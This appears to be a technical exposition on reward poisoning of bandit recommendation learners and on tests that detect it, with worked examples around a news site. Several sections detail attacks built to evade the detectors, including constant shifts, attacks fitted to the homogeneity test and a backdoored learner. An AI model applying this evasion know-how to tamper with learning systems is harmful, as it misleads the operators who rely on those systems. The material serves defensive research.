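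Without a dominating measure, the old formula can imply that a test exists when none does. Larsson and colleagues illustrate this with one observation between 0 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, the source always produces the same unknown value. Under the alternative, every value is equally likely. A mixture of finitely many constant sources puts all its probability on finitely many points, to which the uniform distribution gives probability zero. The distance is therefore 1, and the old formula implies a test without errors. But it is impossible to tell from a single number whether the source would repeat it. Any test that rarely raises an alarm for each fixed value also rarely raises one when the value is random. Two observations would be enough, because a test could check whether they differ.

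The new theorem corrects this by using the closed convex hull. Closing a set adds the limits of its members, so the result depends on which limits count. Larsson and colleagues include a limit when every possible test's alarm probability converges to its alarm probability under that limit. In the example, mixtures of constant sources can approach the uniform distribution in this sense, so the distance is zero and the lowest risk is 1, which is correct. Some limits aren't ordinary probability distributions. For instance, if constant sources give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, a limit can assign zero probability to every finite set of values.

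For a single attack, their theorem implies that no test has power above its false-alarm rate exactly when the distribution of the poisoned record lies in the closed convex hull of the clean class. Constant shifts meet this condition, as do shifts that the attacker picks at random once and then keeps.

Le Cam's own solution was to keep the original distance and broaden the definition of a test. His "generalized tests" may depend on information that the sample does not contain. In the example with one observation, such a test would need a tag stating whether the source is constant or continuous. An operator can sometimes get comparable information about a reward stream, for example from a signed log kept by the module that first collects the scores. The impossibility results apply only to inferences from the rewards and choices that reach the learner, so they do not rule out catching the attacker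 by checking the log.

### Detectable attacks within a hidden family

The formula rates a test by the attack it detects least reliably. If H₁ contains every attack the standard threat model allows, it contains the constant shifts, so the distance is zero and no test has a risk below 1. Individual attacks in H₁ may still be easy to detect.

Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every second score of the best article instead of 0.25 from each. The average is again 0.45, and the total change per pair of scores is the same. After six scores, the operator compares the average of the three odd-numbered scores with that of the three even-numbered ones. On clean data, the difference has subgaussian parameter 0.1 · √(2/3), or about 0.082, so an alarm at differences above 0.222 keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.05. Under the attack, the same rule raises an alarm with probability above 99.9%. However,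 the operator must suspect alternation to choose this comparison, and a test that covers many possible patterns would need more data.

A claim that a test detects reward poisoning is incomplete unless it specifies which attacks. If an operator can justify a narrower set of attacks as H₁, a good test may exist. One possible justification is that the attacker gained access only after the system had started. A constant shift must include the first reward from each arm to stay hidden, and even the attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues leaves that reward unaltered.

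### Means without a limit on the tails

Under the subgaussian assumption, a constant shift in the rewards can go undetected, but dropping the assumption would make matters worse. In 1956, Bahadur and Savage showed that without some restriction on the distribution, even clean data isn't enough to narrow down the mean. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) state the result for confidence sets in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose rewards are unbounded in both directions, and a procedure turns n rewards into a set that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution with a finite mean. Then the set must also contain any other given number with probability at least 1 − α. Its expected length is infinite, so it is useless as an estimate.

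The proof alters the distribution in a way that the sample is unlikely to show. Start with rewards of mean μ and choose any larger number y. Replace each reward, with a small probability ε, by a far larger value z, where

ε = (y − μ)/(z − μ).

The new mean is y, so the procedure's set must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n rewards includes the value z with probability at most nε, and without z the sample is distributed like one from the original distribution. The set must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε under the original distribution too. Moving z further out makes nε arbitrarily small.

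For example, if an arm that usually returns about 0.7 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of returning 10,000 instead, its true mean rises by about 1, to about 1.7. But the rare reward appears in only about 9.5% of samples of 1,000 draws. In the other 90.5%, the average stays near 0.7. A 1-in-10-million chance of returning 10 million raises the mean by the same amount, but that reward appears in only about one in 10,000 such samples.

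Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that if a test of whether a mean exceeds some value has a false-alarm rate of at most α for all distributions with a finite mean, its power is at most α against every alternative. They also explain how a known lower limit on the rewards makes it possible to detect a high mean. If rewards can't be negative, Markov's inequality implies that an arm with a mean of 0.35 or less gives a reward of 0.7 or more with probability at most 1/2. Ten such rewards in a row from such an arm would have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, so seeing them is strong evidence that the mean is above 0.35. No comparable evidence can show that a mean is low, because a rare, huge reward may not have turned up yet.

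An operator who knows an article's honest mean and that scores can't be negative could detect that someone had raised the scores, but would also need a limit on the upper tail to detect that someone had lowered them. Without that limit, scores around 0.45 are compatible with an honest mean of 0.7, because one visit in 40,000 might produce a score of 10,000. A record of 10,000 visits would have a 78% chance of containing no such score.

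### Assumptions that break the equivalence

The constant shift stays hidden because, for every poisoned site, the clean class contains an honest site with the same distribution of scores. An added assumption exposes the attack if it rules out that honest site. Suppose the operator knows that the best article's honest mean is 0.7 and that σ = 0.1. An alarm that sounds when the average of the article's first four scores differs from 0.7 by more than 0.136 has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05 and detects the shift of 0.25 with a probability of about 99%. Such knowledge might come from trusted samples.

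Rough knowledge of an article's true mean can be enough to expose the attack. If the operator knows only that the best article's mean is at least 0.6, a shift of 0.1 could still go unnoticed, but an attacker who leaves the target's scores alone must push the apparent mean below 0.5, which contradicts the known bound. Knowing the mean of an article that is already worse than the target doesn't help, because the attacker has no reason to change its scores.

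The noise affects how quickly a known mean exposes an attack. Larsson and colleagues work out the best test for a single reward between 0 and 1 when each hypothesis only bounds the mean. If honest means are at least 0.7 and poisoned ones at most 0.45, the best rule is to raise an alarm with probability 1 − x after a reward of x. Its worst false-alarm rate is 0.3 and its worst miss rate is 0.45, for a total risk of 0.75, compared with 0.21 for the normal scores above. The hardest case is a pair of articles with click rates of 70% and 45%, because a single click or non-click reveals little.

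Even an operator who knows the honest distribution exactly can't detect all tampering. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) constructs an adversary who shifts each value drawn from a standard normal distribution up or down by a fixed amount a, or leaves it unchanged. The adversary chooses the probabilities of these moves so that the altered values are again independent and standard normal. In a bandit, an attacker who did this to every arm would gain nothing, because the learner would choose each arm as often as it would without the attack. When the operator knows an arm's honest distribution, a perfectly hidden attack on that arm can't change its mean.

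A known reward range exposes the constant shift but not every attack that lowers the mean. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.25 from a score of 0.1 gives an impossible value. With clicks, which are 0 or 1, the first altered reward exposes the attack because it is either −0.25 or 0.75. An attacker can stay within the range and remain hidden by changing some 1s to 0s at random instead. The range rules out overshooting by 100. It also protects the other arms if the target's mean is already at the bottom of the scale, because no permitted change can push their means below it. Jun and colleagues left bounded and discrete rewards to later work.

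A known relation between arms also restricts the attacker. For instance, if the site knows that two articles have equal mean rewards, lowering only one of the means produces rewards that contradict that knowledge. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies linear and combinatorial bandits whose structure alone makes them robust to such attacks.

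## Testing each arm's rewards for a change in mean

An operator who knows nothing about the honest means can still check that each arm's mean stays constant, as the noise model requires. This check misses a constant shift that began with the first reward, but it can catch the many attacks that start later or change in size. The homogeneity test of Wang and colleagues compares each arm's running average with its earlier values. They cite a 1982 paper by Buishand on rainfall records for the idea.

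### The procedure

The operator first chooses σ and δ. Each time the learner picks an arm, the operator updates μ̂, the average of that arm's n rewards so far, and computes the interval from μ̂ − β(n) to μ̂ + β(n), where

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · ln(π²Nn² / (3δ)) )

and N is the number of arms. Each interval is an estimate of the arm's mean with a margin of error. If the mean never changes, all the intervals for that arm should contain it. The operator reports an attack as soon as the intervals of some arm no longer have a point in common.

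An arm's intervals share a common point exactly when the largest lower endpoint is below the smallest upper endpoint, so the test only needs to store those two numbers for each arm instead of every interval.

In the running example, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ten articles, the half-widths are:

| Scores so far (n) | β(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 |

The test raises no alarm if two running averages of the same article's scores differ by at most the sum of their half-widths. The average after 100 scores can be up to 0.416 below the first score, but the averages after 100 and 1,000 scores can differ by at most 0.076. A long honest record therefore limits later changes in the average much more than a single honest score does. The gap between the best article and the target is only 0.2, so an attacker who knows the test has some room to corrupt scores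 without triggering it.

### The false-alarm guarantee

Suppose there is no attack. Imagine that each arm's rewards already lie in a queue, so that the learner's choices determine only how many of them it sees. For the first n rewards of one arm, the subgaussian bound for averages gives

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ β(n)) ≤ 2 exp(−nβ(n)²/(2σ²)) = 6δ/(π²Nn²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the probability that any of this arm's intervals misses its mean is at most δ/N. Adding these bounds over the N arms gives at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains its arm's mean. Each arm's intervals then all share that point, and the test raises no alarm, however long the run is and however the learner picks its arms. Jun and colleagues had already proved the same bound to establish how far the attacker can trust the target's average.

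The guarantee is conservative. If the scores in the running example are normal, the probability that any interval misses its mean is at most about 0.5%, a tenth of the stated rate. Even a miss does not always cause an alarm, because the interval may still overlap all the others. This conservatism somewhat reduces the test's power to detect small changes.

### Why the adaptive attack fails the test

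The attack on UCB1 by Jun and colleagues leaves the first reward from each arm unaltered. After that, whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring that arm's average down to

μ̂_K − 2β(n_K) − Δ₀,

where μ̂_K is the target's average over its n_K rewards and Δ₀ is the safety margin. The term 2β(n_K) covers the error in the target's average, so the attacker doesn't need to know any means. But early in the run this error is large, and the attacker has to push the other arms very low.

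Suppose that Δ₀ = 0.2 and every honest score equals its article's mean. After ten rounds each article has one score, and the learner returns to the best article because its score is the highest. The attacker must now bring that article's average down to 0.5 − 0.72 − 0.2 = −0.42. The honest first score of 0.7 counts towards the average, so the second score has to be −1.54, which means the attacker subtracts 2.24 from it. The first interval ran from 0.34 to 1.06, and the new one runs from −0.70 to −0.14. They don't overlap, so the attacker's first change raises the alarm.

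The test can detect the attack even when the gap between the articles is small. If an arm's first reward was r and the target's was r_K, the attacker's first change lowers that arm's average by (r − r_K) + 2β(1) + Δ₀. The test allows a drop of β(1) + β(2), which is less than 2β(1). If the attacker and the operator use the same δ, the test is certain to raise an alarm in round 11 whenever another article's first score was higher than the target's. In the running example, this happens in at least 92% of runs.

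The attack on epsilon-greedy differs because Jun and colleagues assume that the learner tries the target first. The attacker can then alter the other arms from their first reward, so the record contains no honest rewards from them. Their averages still move, but upwards. The attacker first pushes each of them 0.72 below the target's average, then lets them rise as the target's average becomes more reliable and 2β(n_K) shrinks. If the learner picks all articles equally often, as it does while exploring, and honest scores equal their means, the best article's average rises from −0.22 after one score to 0.20 after ten. At the 17th score, its intervals no longer share a point.

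### The simulations

Wang and colleagues ran this attack against both learners, with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms over 20,000. They used normally distributed rewards, with the noise level and δ of the running example, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Across ten bandit problems, the gap between the first arm and the target doubled from one problem to the next, from β(1)/8 to 64β(1), or from about 0.05 to 23 with ten arms.

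According to the paper, the test detected the attack on UCB1 "with a high probability", and the number of arms and rounds made almost no difference. The paper reports the detection rates only in charts, with those for epsilon-greedy in an appendix. Twenty repetitions are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since even 20 detections in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 86%.

For UCB1, the alarm came soon after the learner had tried every arm once, which agrees with the calculation above. For epsilon-greedy, most alarms also came early, but their timing varied more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the learner's long period of random choice, during which the attacker's changes are smaller. With their settings, epsilon-greedy chose at random for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, or the first 15,000 of 20,000 with 30 arms.

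The simulated problems also made detection fairly easy. The arms' means came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ten times that of the noise, so some arms probably lay far above the target and needed large changes. Jun and colleagues also designed their attack without considering a detector. The simulations support the claim that the test catches this attack, but they don't show how often it would catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

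### Choosing σ, and arms with few rewards

The half-width is proportional to σ, so an operator who assumes 0.2 instead of 0.1 doubles the drop that the test allows after 100 scores, from 0.416 to 0.832. The choice of δ matters far less, since cutting it from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the first interval's half-width only from 0.360 to 0.456. Setting σ too low makes false alarms more likely. If the true noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2 and the operator assumes 0.1, each frequently shown article has about a 7% chance of causing a false alarm on its first score alone.

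With clicks, the usual σ of 1/2 makes the test very weak. The first half-width is 1.80, wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, and after 1,000 visits it is still 0.10. Suppose an article has a 5% click rate over 1,000 visits, and then an attacker deletes every click after that. The running average can't fall by more than about 0.05, so the intervals continue to overlap and the test never raises an alarm. Without the attack, the chance of seeing no clicks in 200 visits would be only about 1 in 28,000. An operator with click data should use a test designed for clicks.

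The test is also weak when an arm has few rewards. A single reward always passes. Two scores trigger the alarm only if they differ by more than 1.28, almost 13 standard deviations. The range check on individual scores is stricter, with a limit of about 1.02. The operator can run both checks and divide the false-alarm rate between them.

### Tests that look for the moment of change

A running average mixes rewards from before and after a change, so the homogeneity test takes longer to detect the change when the honest record before it is longer. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, analyse a detector of the same form before introducing their own method. They find that when the honest record is long, the delay before an alarm grows roughly with the square root of the record's length.

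A change-point test instead compares the rewards on either side of every possible moment of change. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, study such a test for subgaussian data, based on the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR). For each split of an arm's n rewards into the first k and the remaining n − k, the operator computes

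(k(n − k)/n) · (μ̂_before − μ̂_after)² / (2σ²)

and takes the largest value. The factor in front gives more weight to splits with many rewards on both sides. The test raises an alarm when this largest value reaches

6 ln(1 + ln n) + (5/2) ln(4n^(3/2)/δ) + 11,

which keeps the false-alarm probability over the whole run at or below δ. The operator needs to know σ but not the means or the length of the run.

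Suppose an attacker starts subtracting 0.25 from the best article's scores after some number of honest scores. The table shows how many altered scores each test needs to raise an alarm, leaving out random error. In the GLR test, each of the ten articles has a false-alarm rate of 0.005, so that both tests have an overall rate of 0.05. The last row assumes a longer run than the one in the running example.

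| Honest scores before the attack | Homogeneity test | GLR test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 10 | 61 | never |
| 100 | 68 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 184 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 591 | 25 |

Neither test is always better. The GLR test detects a change much faster after many uncorrupted scores. After only ten, it can't detect the change in this example, because its statistic can't exceed about 31 and its threshold is above 40.

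Whether a delay in detection matters depends on how quickly the attack misleads the learner, which also relies on running averages. After 1,000 honest scores, the attacker must alter another 4,000 to bring the best article's average down to the target's 0.5, so even the homogeneity test detects the attack well before then. After ten honest scores, altering 40 is enough, so the alarm at 61 comes too late.

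Both tests fail when there is only one honest score. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that no method can realistically detect a change that occurs right after the first observation, because all the data could plausibly come from one unchanging distribution. An operator who knows the honest mean doesn't have this problem. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, analyse a version of the GLR test for a known distribution before the change. If the operator knows that the best article's mean is 0.7, their formula guarantees an alarm within 21 altered scores with 95% probability, even if the attack starts with the first score.

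Their guarantee for unknown means is much weaker. In the same example, it applies only after at least 98 honest scores, and after twice that many it ensures an alarm within about 196 altered ones. The table's figure of 22 suggests that the true delay is far shorter. Huang and Veeravalli also found delays well below their bound, which they describe as quite loose, in simulations with 200,000 trials for each change time. They prove that the time needed to detect a change reliably grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the run's length, even for a detector that knows both distributions.

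The GLR test also takes more computation, because the operator has to re-examine every split after each reward. Huang and Veeravalli searched only the last 700 or so splits in their simulations.

### Frequent false alarms in exchange for speed

Many change detectors instead control the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm on clean data. The main method of Shekhar and Ramdas compares intervals computed forwards from the first observation with those computed backwards from the latest one. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a simpler version, which starts a new series of intervals at every observation and raises an alarm when the intervals no longer have a common point. If each series has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/α. With α = 0.001, this permits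 a false alarm about every 1,000 visits, or around ten false alarms in the running example.

That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to look at a chart, but not if it shuts down the site. Shekhar and Ramdas show that giving the n-th series an error probability of 6α/(π²n²) limits the chance of any false alarm to α. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

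Their method has an advantage for rewards between 0 and 1 because its delay depends on how much the distributions differ, not just on the difference in means. The deleted clicks in the earlier example change the mean by only 0.05, but a long run without any clicks is very unlikely for an honest article. However, the proof requires a very long honest record before the attack, about 437,000 visits for a change of 0.05 and α = 0.001. The method may work with far fewer, but an operator would have to check this by simulation.

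### Comparing blocks of rewards

Comparing only recent blocks of rewards also ignores old rewards, and it takes less computation. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024), which studies bandits whose means change from time to time, includes a test that raises an alarm when a statistic computed from a window of w rewards exceeds a threshold. The test can't raise an alarm for an arm until that arm has w rewards.

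Suppose the operator compares the average of an article's last 50 scores with that of the 50 before them. For clean scores, the difference has subgaussian parameter 0.02. With at most one comparison per visit, a threshold of 0.102 keeps the probability of any false alarm over 10,000 visits below 0.05. If a shift of 0.25 starts after a long run of clean scores, the alarm comes after about 21 altered scores, however long the clean run was.

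But a block test can miss gradual changes. If an attacker lowers the mean by another 0.001 with each score, the means of the two blocks differ by only 0.05 and the test raises no alarm, although the mean falls by 0.25 over 250 scores. The homogeneity test would catch this drift after about 273 scores, because it compares the current average with early ones. The block test also needs 100 scores from an article before its first comparison. Under the attack on UCB1 with a margin of 0.2, the learner picks each non-target article at most about 23 times, so the block test would never start on the articles that the attacker alters.

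### Honest drift and the response to an alarm

All these tests can detect a change in the rewards but not its cause. Suppose an article goes stale over a week in which the site shows it 2,000 times, and its expected score falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.4. If we ignore noise, the homogeneity test reports an attack after about 1,015 visits, although nobody has tampered with the scores. The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each arm's mean stays constant unless there is an attack. A higher σ would postpone the alarm but would also let an attacker make larger changes.

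When a bandit's means can change without an attack, an alarm is useful whatever its cause. Huang and Veeravalli developed their test for learners that discard their old estimates and restart when the rewards change. Wang and colleagues mention restarting as one possible response to an attack, but don't address which response to choose. Restarting can make matters worse if the attacker is still active. If the attacker keeps subtracting 0.25 from every score except the target's, the new record contains only shifted scores for those arms, and no test on that record alone can reveal the attack. The operator should therefore keep the old record and compare new rewards with it.

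For that comparison, the operator needs to know which of the old rewards came before the change, but the alarm gives only the latest possible date. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) describes how to construct a confidence set for the moment of change from the data up to the alarm. The method works with any detector and makes no assumptions about the distributions before or after the change. However, Saha and Ramdas proved in 2026 that no such set has an unconditional coverage guarantee if the detector's average run length is bounded, because such a detector will eventually raise an alarm on clean data, where there is no change to find. If there has been a change, the operator can check the dates in the set against the site's access logs and the articles' publication history.

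## What an attack can achieve without failing the test

The homogeneity test allows an arm's average after n rewards to differ from its first reward by at most β(1) + β(n). In the running example, β(1) is 0.36 and β(1,000) is 0.02, so an article whose first score was 0.7 raises the alarm if its average after 1,000 scores is below 0.32. As the record grows, this threshold rises toward 0.34.

If the first rewards are genuine, passing the test also limits how far an attacker can shift an arm's long-run average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every genuine first reward lies within β(1) of its arm's mean, so a long-run average that passes is within about 2β(1), or 0.72, of the honest mean. This guarantee is weak for a site whose best article is only 0.2 better than the target. If the attacker also altered the first reward, passing the test sets no limit.

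### The threshold

Wang and colleagues work out what an attacker can do within these limits when the learner is UCB1 or epsilon-greedy. Let r₁ be the first observed reward of the arm that the learner tries first, and μ_K the target's mean. The outcome depends on whether r₁ exceeds

μ_K + β(1).

If r₁ is high enough, an attack that passes the test will, with high probability, fail to make the learner favour the target. If r₁ is lower, an attack can pass the test and succeed with high probability, using total corruption that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

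In the running example, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86. The site shows its best article first. That article has a mean score of 0.7, and its first score is below the threshold about 94.5% of the time, which leaves the site open to attack. If the article's mean were 1.0, the first score would be below the threshold only about 8% of the time.

### Why a high first reward protects the learner

As long as the test raises no alarm, the first arm's average stays above r₁ − β(1) − β(N₁), where N₁ is the number of times the learner has picked it. UCB1 adds a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / N₁) to that average. From round 14 on in the running example, the bonus is larger than β(N₁), so the arm's index stays above r₁ − β(1) whatever the attacker does to its later rewards. If r₁ − β(1) is higher than μ_K, the target's index can't stay above the first arm's for long unless the attacker keeps raising the target's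 rewards. The target's bonus shrinks as the learner picks it, and without those increases its average settles near μ_K.

Write Δ for the distance between r₁ and the threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that without an alarm, and with probability at least 1 − 1/T³, the learner picks the target at most

max{ 3C/Δ, 81σ² ln T / Δ², (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5) }

times, where C is the total attack cost. With a first score of 1.0 in the running example, Δ is 0.14 and the second term is about 382. To get the target shown 9,800 times out of 10,000, the attacker would have to spend more than 450, and that amount grows in proportion to the number of visits.

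Epsilon-greedy has no bonus to offset β(N₁). Its protection comes from random exploration, which keeps adding rewards from the first arm until β(N₁) is small, but this can take a long time. With the least exploration that the theorem allows, the learner picks the first article at random only about 20 times in 10,000 visits, and the attacker can still hold that article's average 0.47 below its first score. A first score of 0.9 is above the threshold but wouldn't protect the target's rivals in a run of that length. The paper's bound on how often the learner picks the target is also too large to be useful here, because it contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of rewards needed to make β(N₁) small. For a first score of 1.0, the bound exceeds 10³⁹. For epsilon-greedy, this half of the result is therefore informative only for extremely long runs.

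### How an attack succeeds below the threshold

The attack by Wang and colleagues leaves the first arm's first reward, r₁, unchanged. When the learner first tries each of the other non-target arms, the attacker subtracts enough to put the reward at least 2β(1) + 2β(1, η) below r₁, where η is the attacker's chosen failure probability and β(1, η) is β(1) with η in place of δ. The attacker then subtracts the same amount from every later reward of that arm. Since the shift is constant, the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than without an attack.

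The first arm needs different treatment because its first reward is already on record. Each time the learner returns to it, the attacker sets the reward so that the running average equals

r₁ − β(1) − β(N₁),

the lowest value that the test permits. The average rises towards r₁ − β(1) as N₁ grows. When r₁ is below the threshold, that limit is below μ_K, so the learner comes to prefer the target.

With a first score of 0.7 and η = 0.05, the theorem guarantees with about 95% probability that UCB1 shows the best article at most 33 times in 10,000 visits. If honest scores equal their means, UCB1 actually shows it about 8 times, and the changes to its scores add up to about 4. The other eight articles start at −0.74 or lower, and the site shows each once.

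The guarantee weakens near the threshold, because the bound on picks grows with the inverse square of the distance to it. For a first score of 0.85, the bound is roughly 8,000, which does little to limit picks in a run of 10,000 visits. For epsilon-greedy, the cost bound grows even faster, with the inverse fourth power.

The paper's simulations agree with the theory on either side of the threshold. Wang and colleagues set r₁ − μ_K to 0.8β(1) and then to 1.2β(1), which in the running example would mean first scores of about 0.79 and 0.93. With the lower value, the number of target picks grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and with the higher value the attack failed. They also compared their attack with that of Jun and colleagues, counting target picks only until the first alarm. The older attack soon triggered an alarm, so its count stayed small, while theirs continued to the end of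 the run.

### The probability of detecting a successful attack

Wang and colleagues also turn the threshold into a statement about the test's power. Take any attack on UCB1 that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in all sufficiently long runs. For any γ > 0, once the run is long enough, the test detects the attack with probability at least

1 − ε/(1 − 1/T³) − P(r₁ ≤ μ_K + β(1) + γ).

In runs where r₁ exceeds the threshold by more than γ, an undetected attack almost always fails, so an attack that rarely fails must rarely go undetected in those runs. The last term covers the remaining runs, where the proof assumes that the test never detects the attack.

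Suppose the first article has a mean of 1.0, its first score is genuine, and ε and γ are both 0.05. The bound is about 77%, and 10,000 visits are enough for an attack that gets the target shown 9,800 times with an attack cost below about 160. At a site where the mean is 0.7, the last term alone is about 98% and the bound is negative, so the same test with the same settings no longer has a useful guarantee.

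### Who controls the first reward

Wang and colleagues describe the first arm's reward as "out of anyone's control", but in their threat model the attacker can alter any reward, including the first. Their theorem on failed attacks is still correct because its r₁ is the reward the learner observes, after any change.

This is why the threshold doesn't contradict the earlier result that a constant shift from the first round escapes every test. If an attacker subtracts 0.6 from every score of an article with a mean of 1.0, the article's first observed score is about 0.4, well below 0.86. The detection bound still holds, but its last term is almost 1, so it guarantees nothing.

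The threshold protects the learner only if the first reward passes unaltered, which may happen because the attacker gained access too late or doesn't yet know how much to subtract. The protection therefore depends as much on the attacker's ignorance as on the power of the test. In the first round, the attacker has seen no rewards from any other arm and can't tell whether 0.7 is high or low for this site. But an attacker who has read the site's published rankings or watched an earlier run may know the gaps between arms well enough, and one who doesn't mind implausible scores can subtract 100 without knowing them.

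The order of the first picks matters for the same reason. If the learner tries the target first, the attacker can compare every other arm with the target's reward and shift that arm's rewards from the first one onwards, so the threshold protects none of them. With ten articles in random order, the target comes first in one run out of ten.

### Comparing single rewards

The attack by Wang and colleagues evades their own test, but other tests detect it easily. The following values come from applying their attack rule to a first score of 0.7.

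| Score number | Score received | Running average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 to 1.06 |
| 2 | −0.58 | 0.06 | −0.22 to 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.34 |

All the later intervals end exactly where the first one begins. Wang and colleagues define the intervals without their endpoints, so intervals that only touch have no point in common. Read literally, their test would raise an alarm at the second score. The attacker can avoid this by keeping the average slightly higher.

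The second score is harder to disguise. To lower the average of two scores by β(1) + β(2), the attacker must make the second score 1.28 lower than the first, twice that amount. Two genuine scores that each lie within β(1) of the mean are less than 0.72 apart. The difference between two independent scores has subgaussian parameter σ√2, so the probability of a difference of 0.72 or more is below 1 in 200,000. An operator who compares only the first two scores of each of the ten articles could flag any difference above 0.49 and keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.05.

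Wang and colleagues don't consider this comparison. It needs σ, as their test does, but no baseline data. The earlier range check, which limits the difference between the highest and lowest scores to 1.02, would also catch the attack.

The order of the scores is another clue, and using it doesn't require knowing σ. The later scores contain no noise because the attacker fixes the running average exactly. The scores rise at every step from the second to the eighth. The probability that seven independent draws from one distribution come out in strictly rising order is at most 1 in 5,040.

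The first scores of the other eight articles would look odd too, because they would all be identical. The attacker lowers each score to the same level and no further. The noise model permits this, since an honest article could always return the same score, but an operator who knows that scores vary would notice. An attacker could avoid this by lowering some scores more than necessary.

A gentler attack can also pass these checks. Suppose the attacker leaves the first score of 0.7 unchanged, subtracts 0.3 from all the article's later scores, and treats the other articles as before. The later scores keep their genuine noise and average about 0.4. The second score is more than 0.49 below the first in only about 3% of runs. The operator could compare the first score with the average of many later ones, but for ten articles the subgaussian bound allows a difference of 0.35. UCB1 would show the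 best article about 75 times in 10,000 visits, and the changes to its scores would total about 22. Comparing single rewards therefore exposes the published attack, but not every attack that exploits an honest first reward. The limit of 0.35 is barely lower than β(1), so a better test of this kind would not move the threshold much.

### Other learners

The threshold depends on the learner as well as the test. Wang and colleagues aim to prove that some learners that make few wrong choices on clean data can still be attacked stealthily, whatever the first reward is. They build such a learner by adding a backdoor to UCB1.

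This learner has a list of preset reward values for each arm. In rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it checks whether the reward equals the preset value for some arm k. As long as the checks succeed, it keeps picking arm k, except in the round after a check, when it tosses a coin to choose between arm k and a neighbouring arm. The toss also determines which value the reward must equal at the next check. If a check fails, the learner discards its history and runs ordinary UCB1 from then on.

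An attacker who knows the preset values can supply the right one at every check. There are only 14 checks in 10,000 rounds, and the learner picks the target in nearly every round between them. Genuine rewards rarely continue the pattern, because no fixed distribution can give a high probability to every value the coin might require. The probability that the pattern first breaks at a check in round t is at most 4/t, so each check adds at most about 4 wasted rounds on average. Regret on clean data therefore stays logarithmic.

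The printed proof that this attack is stealthy has a gap. It assumes the target's rewards are unaltered, but from round 4 on, every check falls in a round where the learner has picked the target. The preset values don't depend on the target's true mean, and if they are far from that mean, the target's average jumps and the homogeneity test raises an alarm. The construction could probably be repaired by hiding the preset values in the last decimal places of the rewards, so the attacker would need to make only tiny changes.

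Wang and colleagues then ask which learners are safe from such a backdoor, and the answer depends on the learner's own randomness. They define two classes, both based on runs in which every arm's average stays close to its mean. Learners in the stricter class, which includes UCB1, must always have low regret when such a run is long enough. Learners in the wider class, which also includes epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, may fail with a small probability because of their own random choices. A slightly modified version of the backdoored learner, which keeps its history when a check fails, belongs to the wider class. On clean data, its coin tosses soon break the pattern. An attacker who sees each choice before setting the reward can respond to every toss, and so can make this normally rare failure happen every time.

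The stricter class also has a threshold, but a higher one. If r₁ exceeds μ_K + 2β(1), an undetected attack fails with high probability in long runs. The proof relies on the test's criterion, which avoids an alarm only if each arm's intervals share a point. The record then looks like a clean one in which these points are the means. A learner in the stricter class must do well on a problem with those means, where the first arm is better than the target, so it can't pick the target most of the time.

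In the running example, this threshold is 1.22. A first article with a mean of 1.0 would give a reward above it in only about 1.4% of runs. The proof also explicitly assumes that the attacker leaves the first reward from each arm unaltered. Epsilon-greedy belongs to the wider class and still has a threshold, so randomness alone doesn't make a learner vulnerable at every first reward. But a guarantee of low regret on clean data doesn't prove that a randomised learner has a threshold.

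### Cheaper attacks make larger changes

Keeping the total change to the rewards small to avoid detection, as Liu and Shroff suggest, can backfire. Jun and colleagues needed a total change of order log T to mislead UCB1. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo (2024) reduces this to order √(log T), apart from smaller factors, and proves that no attack on UCB1 can succeed with substantially less.

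As with a larger constant shift, the saving comes from making the learner give up on each arm sooner. Suppose the learner picks the best arm n times in T rounds. To keep its index below the target's at the end, the attacker must lower its average by roughly

Δ + 3σ√(ln T / n),

where Δ is now the gap between the two arms' means. The total change is n times this amount, so it is smallest when n = 1. In the running example, one change of about 1.1 is enough. If the learner picks the article 100 times, the average change is only about 0.28, but the total is about 28. Lowering the total cost therefore makes each change larger.

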